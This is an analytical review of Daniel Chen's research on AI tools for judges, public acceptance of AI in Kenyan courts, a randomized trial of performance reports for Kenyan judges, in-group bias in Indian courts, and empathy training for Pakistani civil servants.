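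In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate relevant facts that only the judge sees, such as remorse, from noise, such as tiredness. Both make a judge harder to predict. In bail cases, researchers can sometimes tell them apart by checking what defendants did after release. Angelova and colleagues, whose study is in the review, did this for 62 judges. Some judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it didn't have, like aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which say little about risk. Asylum researchers have no similar check because they rarely learn what happens to people after deportation.

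### The incremental approach

Chen advises courts to introduce AI slowly. In a chapter for DIME, the World Bank's impact evaluation group, he and Manuel Ramos Maqueda argue against starting with software that recommends decisions, because judges may reject the advice or follow it selectively. They cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky. The algorithm's recommendations would have reduced disparities, but judges paid attention to them only in some cases, which could make disparities worse.

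Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the research gives another reason for caution, because algorithmic advice had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and judges often overrode it. In the first randomized field trial of a bail algorithm, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendation.

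Chen and Ramos Maqueda propose four stages instead:

1. AI starts as a support tool, which can show judges how they would usually decide a case like the one in front of them. A version for asylum seekers estimates their chances from their nationality, the hearing location and the judge.
2. It then monitors choices and alerts judges to decisions that look inconsistent.
3. As a coach, it explains those inconsistencies and gives each judge feedback.
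4. Finally, it brings in advice from other experts. In a prototype for mediators in Peru, users answer one another's questions and rate the answers.

The stages resemble those in *A Better Way to Onboard AI* (2020), a *Harvard Business Review* article Chen wrote with Boris Babic, Theodoros Evgeniou and Anne-Laure Fayard. They advise companies to treat an AI system like a new employee, who starts as an assistant and becomes a monitor, then a coach, and eventually a teammate.

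The order makes sense, since a judge can ignore a bad prompt more easily than a court can undo a bad automated decision. But Chen's own work points to a weakness in the first stage. A judge's past decisions are a good guide to whether a ruling is out of character, but they don't reliably show whether it is right. If a judge has refused nearly everyone from one country for ten years, the software will predict another refusal, and the judge may find that reassuring. Comparisons with other judges would help more, but they come later in the sequence.

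There is also little direct evidence that the full sequence works. Most of the tools in the chapter were still in development. The only example with a randomized trial, in Chile, gave court managers figures on their court's performance and did not coach judges on their rulings. Chen has run other trials with courts, including one in Kenya, but they mostly concern delays and training.

Chen is developing these ideas in a book, *Machine Justice*. According to CASBS, it treats the safety of AI in courts as a matter of institutional design and the rule of law, not only as a technical problem. In Kentucky, for example, testing only the algorithm would have shown that it reduced disparities, but would have missed the harm that came from how judges used it.

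### Do people accept AI in court?

Even a tool that improves rulings could damage a court if the public thinks the tool is illegitimate. Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, including Chen, tested this in *The rule of law or the rule of robots?* (2026). They surveyed 2,246 people in Kenya, where courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region. They asked about AI that does a law clerk's job of legal research for a judge, not about AI judges.

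Each participant read four short stories about someone who broke the wording of a rule but not its purpose, or the reverse. In one story from *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, even though motorcycle taxis are banned there for safety. The court then decides whether he broke the rule. Some participants read that a legal researcher had guided the court, and others read that "a special computer program" had. All rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

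The average was 3.51 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. Flanagan and colleagues had registered their prediction of no difference in advance, and the data were about 25 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The program scored 0.12 points lower in one of the four stories, about sleeping in a train station. People cared more about how the court read the rule. Decisions that followed its purpose averaged 3.59, and those that followed its wording averaged 3.40.

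This is good evidence that Kenyans do not object to AI research in principle. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to a real system, because nothing in the stories suggested that the program might invent a precedent, as chatbots have done in real cases. Flanagan and colleagues also did not test whether people mind being unable to see how the program reached its answer.

People do seem to object when a machine makes the decision. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Benjamin Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, though it only narrowed for some groups. This supports Daniel Chen's view that judges should stay in charge. Worryingly, human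 review also closed the gap when the human barely checked the recommendation, so a court could win the public's trust with a judge who approves whatever the software suggests.

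## What has he tested with courts and governments?

Chen's experiments with courts and governments have mostly tested information and training, not AI. One gave Kenyan judges a one-page report on delays in their courts, and another was meant to make new Pakistani officials more altruistic. He and his co-authors reported large benefits from both, but some of the main findings changed between drafts.

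### DE JURE and AMICUS

Much of Chen's work on courts outside the United States has been connected with DE JURE (Data and Evidence for Justice Reform), part of the World Bank's impact evaluation group. According to the World Bank, DE JURE has studied slow courts, biased decisions and poor access to justice with governments in countries including Chile, Croatia, India, Kenya, Peru and Senegal.

Chen was DE JURE's lead principal investigator by November 2022, when a draft of the Kenyan study listed him as such. He was probably an outside academic, not World Bank staff, since he gave a Toulouse email address and three of his co-authors gave World Bank ones. It is unclear when he took on the role or whether he still has it. Undated profiles by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and the International Growth Centre list it as current, but the March 2026 draft of the Kenyan study gives only his Toulouse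 and CNRS posts.

His more recent profile at the Berkman Klein Center lists AMICUS instead, which stands for Analytical Metrics for Informed Courtroom Understanding and Strategy. Much like DE JURE, AMICUS aims to measure the speed, quality and accessibility of courts, and their effects on growth, violence and corruption. It may be an academic successor to DE JURE, but no formal link is known. It is unclear how much AMICUS has done.

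### Measure, diagnose, experiment

In *The data revolution in justice* (2025), Ramos-Maqueda and Chen recommend that courts reform in three steps. Courts first measure their work, such as how many cases they receive and how long each one takes. They then use the same records to find the causes of a problem. Finally, they test a solution, either in a randomized controlled trial or by introducing it in stages, so that courts still waiting can serve as a comparison. The courts that try a reform first can be chosen by lottery.

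Ramos-Maqueda and Chen accept that many courts will find this difficult. Courts' databases often don't match, few of their staff can analyze data, and the people in the records never agreed to take part in research. They also cite the economist Matthieu Chemin, who found that judicial reforms raised firms' productivity only when the reforms improved speed, quality and access together. Chen's next experiment, with Chemin, tested a much smaller reform.

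### One page for Kenyan judges

Until 2015, Kenyan courts kept their records on paper, so nobody could count how often they adjourned (postponed) cases. In the first digital records, 22% of High Court hearings ended in an adjournment, which typically delayed the case by three months. The court itself caused 27% of adjournments, often because the judge was away and nobody had warned the people who came.

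*Making Information Actionable* (Chemin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges would adjourn fewer cases if they received a summary of these figures. Each court's page showed its clearance rate (cases resolved as a percentage of cases filed), its top three reasons for adjournments, and how much the clearance rate was predicted to rise without each of them. In February 2019, for example, the magistrate court in Baricho received 41 civil cases and resolved 15, a clearance rate of 37%. It adjourned civil cases 29 times, 16 of them because the court was not sitting. The predicted gain from eliminating those 16 adjournments was 27 percentage points.

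The prediction came from a regression on past records. In civil cases, a court's clearance rate was five percentage points higher in months when the share of appearances ending in adjournment was one point lower. The predicted gain is five times the share of appearances adjourned for a given reason, so Baricho's 27 points imply a share of about 5.4%. This is only a correlation, and a staff shortage might cause both more adjournments and a lower clearance rate.

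The trial covered 123 court stations, which are compounds that can hold a High Court and a magistrate court. Chemin and colleagues grouped the stations by region and speed, then assigned them at random. In 41 stations, only the judges received the page. In another 41, the judges also had to discuss it with a committee of lawyers, police, prosecutors and local representatives. The remaining 41 received nothing. The pages went out once in February 2019 and then each quarter from August 2021 to August 2022, with instructions from the Chief Justice to act on them.

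The single page in 2019 had no significant effect. The table shows the effects of the quarterly pages, with both treated groups combined and standard errors in brackets. All rows except the last are for High Courts.

| Outcome | Level in control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances ending in adjournment | 6.3% | −4.3 points (1.9) |
| Hearings ending in adjournment | 18% | −7.0 points (3.7) |
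| Time to resolve a case | 993 days | −107 days (39) |
| New cases per court per day | 2.0 | +1.0 (0.5) |
| Cases resolved per court per day | 2.2 | +0.5 (0.3) |
| Public trust in courts, out of 100 | 54 | +8.3 (4.4) |

Chemin and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 20,000 adjournments. They also say it halved the share of hearings adjourned, from 20% to 10%, but the estimate in their table is a 39% fall. Magistrate courts, which account for 12.5 million of the 14.5 million appearances in the data, showed no improvement. Chemin and colleagues suggest that High Courts had more room to improve because their cases take almost three times as long. But they report the same starting adjournment rate for both kinds of court, so this explanation is incomplete.

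The 107-day reduction is encouraging but hard to explain by fewer adjournments alone. At four hearings per case, seven fewer adjournments per hundred hearings would save only about 25 days. Shorter appearances, where the court gives directions, would add somewhat to that saving. Chemin and colleagues suggest that delays compound and that judges may have worked harder in other ways. The estimate covers only cases filed between August and December 2021 and resolved by March 2023, while a typical case takes 2.7 years. Chemin and colleagues report similar results from methods that allow for unfinished cases.

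Faster courts seem to have attracted more cases, especially commercial ones. Chemin and colleagues say that courts kept up, but resolved cases rose by only about half as much as new ones. Both estimates are imprecise, so the backlog could have grown or stayed the same. Appeals did not increase, which is some evidence that judges did not rush their decisions. The evidence on trust is weaker, because the survey took place in November 2021, when courts had received at most two of the quarterly pages. By 2024 the effect was smaller and no longer clearly different from zero.

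### Two explanations of the same trial

In an earlier draft, *Data Science for Justice* (2022), Chemin, Chen and colleagues reported different results. They found that the single page of 2019 had made cases 22% shorter, but only where judges shared it with the committees. Most of the improvement was in adjournments caused by people outside the court, such as lawyers and witnesses, and they concluded that lack of effort by judges was not the main problem. They also found that firms signed more written employment contracts and that wages rose.

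In the 2026 draft, both treated groups did equally well, and about four-fifths of the fall in adjournments came from adjournments caused by the court itself. Chemin and colleagues now argue that judges work harder when their superiors can see their performance. They leave contracts and investment to future research. The change had begun by July 2024, when Chemin, Chen and colleagues gave the figure of 20,000 adjournments in *Data Science for Justice*. But Ramos-Maqueda and Chen repeated the 22% figure and the wage results in their 2025 article.

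The newer results are the better guide because they cover a full year of regular reports and the researchers had planned in advance to analyze High Courts and magistrate courts separately. But the trial can't show that visibility alone changed the judges' behavior. Both treated groups also received the Chief Justice's instructions, which might have had an effect even without any figures. A fourth group that received only the letter would have helped to separate the effect of the instructions from that of visibility.

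### Looking for bias in Indian courts

Chen, Elliott Ash, Sam Asher and colleagues used 5 million criminal cases to test whether defendants in India did better when the judge shared their gender or religion. Court records give names but not religion, so the researchers used software trained to infer gender and religion from names. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the study, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, in 2025, after it had circulated as a working paper.

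Ramos-Maqueda and Chen summarize the result as showing no bias by gender, religion or caste, even though women, Muslims and lower castes are underrepresented among India's judges. They contrast it with Kenya, where judges were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to grant a criminal appeal if the defendant was from their own ethnic group.

With so many cases, a large average tendency for Indian judges to favor their own group would probably have shown up. Mistakes by the software could hide a small one. If Hindu and Muslim defendants were equally common and the software misclassified 10% of each group, a true advantage of 2 points for defendants who share the judge's religion would look like 1.6 points.

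Judges can treat a group badly without favoring their own. Suppose Hindu and Muslim judges both acquit 20% of Hindu defendants and 15% of Muslim defendants. A test for in-group bias would find none, but Muslims would still be acquitted less often. That gap might come from prejudice or from differences in the cases. In-group bias could also average zero because some judges favor their own group while others are harder on it.

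The test also misses anything that happens before the case reaches the judge. Ramos-Maqueda and Chen cite an American study in which Black defendants received sentences 10% longer than those of white defendants with similar records and alleged crimes, mainly because prosecutors more often chose charges with mandatory minimum sentences for Black defendants. Similar charging decisions in India could put more people from one group in prison even if every judge applied the law fairly.

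### Training Pakistani officials in empathy

Chen has also tested whether training can change how officials treat the public. The participants were civil servants, not politicians, although *Altruism in Governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) calls them "junior ministers". An earlier version, *Training Effective Altruism* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2022), gives their actual title as Assistant Commissioner. These officials manage local services such as water and schools, advise cabinet ministers and settle some disputes as magistrates.

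The experiment included all 213 recruits selected from the 14,521 people who took one year's entrance exam. In an earlier survey at their training academy, about 70% of new officers said they had joined mainly for the power and perks. The researchers randomly assigned each recruit to one of four recorded lectures of about 15 minutes.

One group of 53 learned that empathy is useful. The lecturer asked why a company like Google would pay to train its staff in empathy, told stories of admired officials, and described research on managers who get better work from their staff by showing empathy. A second group of 54 learned that empathy is malleable, meaning people can become more empathetic. A third group of 53 heard both messages, and a placebo group of 53 heard about macroeconomics. Everyone wrote about their lecture and, two weeks later, discussed it online with others who had heard the same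 one. They then listened to a talk on emotional intelligence and played 12 games that measured traits such as generosity, cooperation and trust.

Only the first group changed. The table compares it with the placebo group, with times counted roughly from the lecture.

| Outcome | When | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity to another player | 2 weeks | +6 points |
| Generosity to UNICEF | 2 weeks | +20 points |
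| Agreed to give blood | 2 months | +25 points |
| Chose to visit an orphanage, not attend a talk | 4 months | +20 points |
| Volunteered to teach at a poor school | 4 to 6 months | +20 points |
| Teamwork score at the academy | 6 months | +0.5 standard deviations |

Mehmood and colleagues summarize the effect on altruism as at least 0.4 standard deviations. An increase of 0.4 would move an officer from the middle of the placebo group to ahead of about 66% of it. The effects in the two generosity games were about 0.3 to 0.5, so "at least" is slightly too strong. The treated officers also cooperated better and seemed to lie less in a dice game that rewarded high rolls, but they became no more trusting, patient or competitive.

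In the blood donation test, volunteers from a blood bank in Lahore, which was very short of blood during the pandemic, phoned the officers. They told a random half that the bank urgently needed their exact blood type, and the rest only that it needed blood. The lecture on the usefulness of empathy more than doubled agreement to donate among those asked for their own type, and made no clear difference among the others. Mehmood and colleagues infer that the officers who heard the lecture were thinking about whether their blood would help someone.

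That is plausible, but the result depends on about 26 officers who heard this lecture and received the specific request. The researchers recorded only whether officers agreed and booked an appointment on the phone, not whether they gave blood.

### Why did the combined lecture fail?

It is strange that the third group did not change, since its members also heard that empathy is useful. Mehmood and colleagues explain this with a model in which people do good partly to see themselves, and be seen, as good people:

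$$a = \frac{v_a + v_y\,y}{k} + \frac{\mu}{1+\theta^2y^2}$$

Here $a$ is how much good a person does, $v_a$ is how much they want to do it for its own sake, $y$ is the personal benefit, and $v_y$ is how much they care about that benefit. Doing good is harder when $k$ is higher, and $\mu$ is how much they care about their image. A high $\theta$ means that good deeds are poor evidence of good character, which makes the last term smaller.

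The lecture on usefulness raises $y$. The lecture on malleability may raise $\theta$, because if people can easily change, a good deed today is weaker evidence of what they are really like. The two messages could therefore cancel out. However, a higher $y$ also shrinks the last term, because a good deed is less impressive when it benefits the person doing it. The model allows the combined lecture to help, harm or do nothing, so the result does little to confirm the model.

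### Were the officers trying to please?

Mehmood and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that officers who heard a lecture in favor of empathy acted generously because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The officers responded only to the specific request for blood, those who heard that empathy is malleable did not change, and the academy itself collected the data on visits and test scores. Scores in research methods, which should not depend on empathy, did not change either.

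These checks make it unlikely that the officers were only trying to please the researchers, but it is harder to rule out that they were trying to impress the academy. Its director had sent out the lectures, one of which said that empathy would help their careers, and the academy then let them choose between visiting an orphanage and hearing a talk. An ambitious officer could have chosen the orphanage to impress the academy. If so, the change might not last once the officer had a post and nobody was watching. The combined lecture gave the same career advice and failed, which counts against this explanation but also makes the main result harder to trust.

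The best evidence of a lasting change would be how the officers governed. In the 2022 version of the paper, Mehmood and colleagues reported that, a year after the training, officers who had heard the lecture on usefulness were at least 50% more likely to choose social policies in their budget requests and recommended more than four times as much extra funding for those policies. This happened only among officers who had also received a book on empathy. They also reported that these officers wrote "we" more often than "I" on social media. The main text of the 2024 version includes neither finding.

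The two versions also differ on the method. In the 2022 version, officers chose between a high and a low chance of getting the empathy book, and the games offered gift vouchers as prizes. In the 2024 version, the researchers randomly assigned either that book or one on statistics, and they describe the games as having no incentives. The 2022 version presents the training as a test of effective altruism, the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of using evidence to do the most good. The 2024 version mostly calls it training in the usefulness of empathy, which is more accurate for a lecture about career benefits.

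Mehmood and colleagues call their results a first step and ask others to repeat the experiment. They calculate that it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations, depending on the outcome, and small studies that find significant effects often overestimate them. The results are most likely to apply to other new recruits at similar academies, since experienced officials may have firmer habits and less reason to impress a trainer. Repeating the study could be difficult even at the same academy, because researchers could assign lectures at random only after the pandemic moved training online. The academy's rules for on-site training did not allow it.
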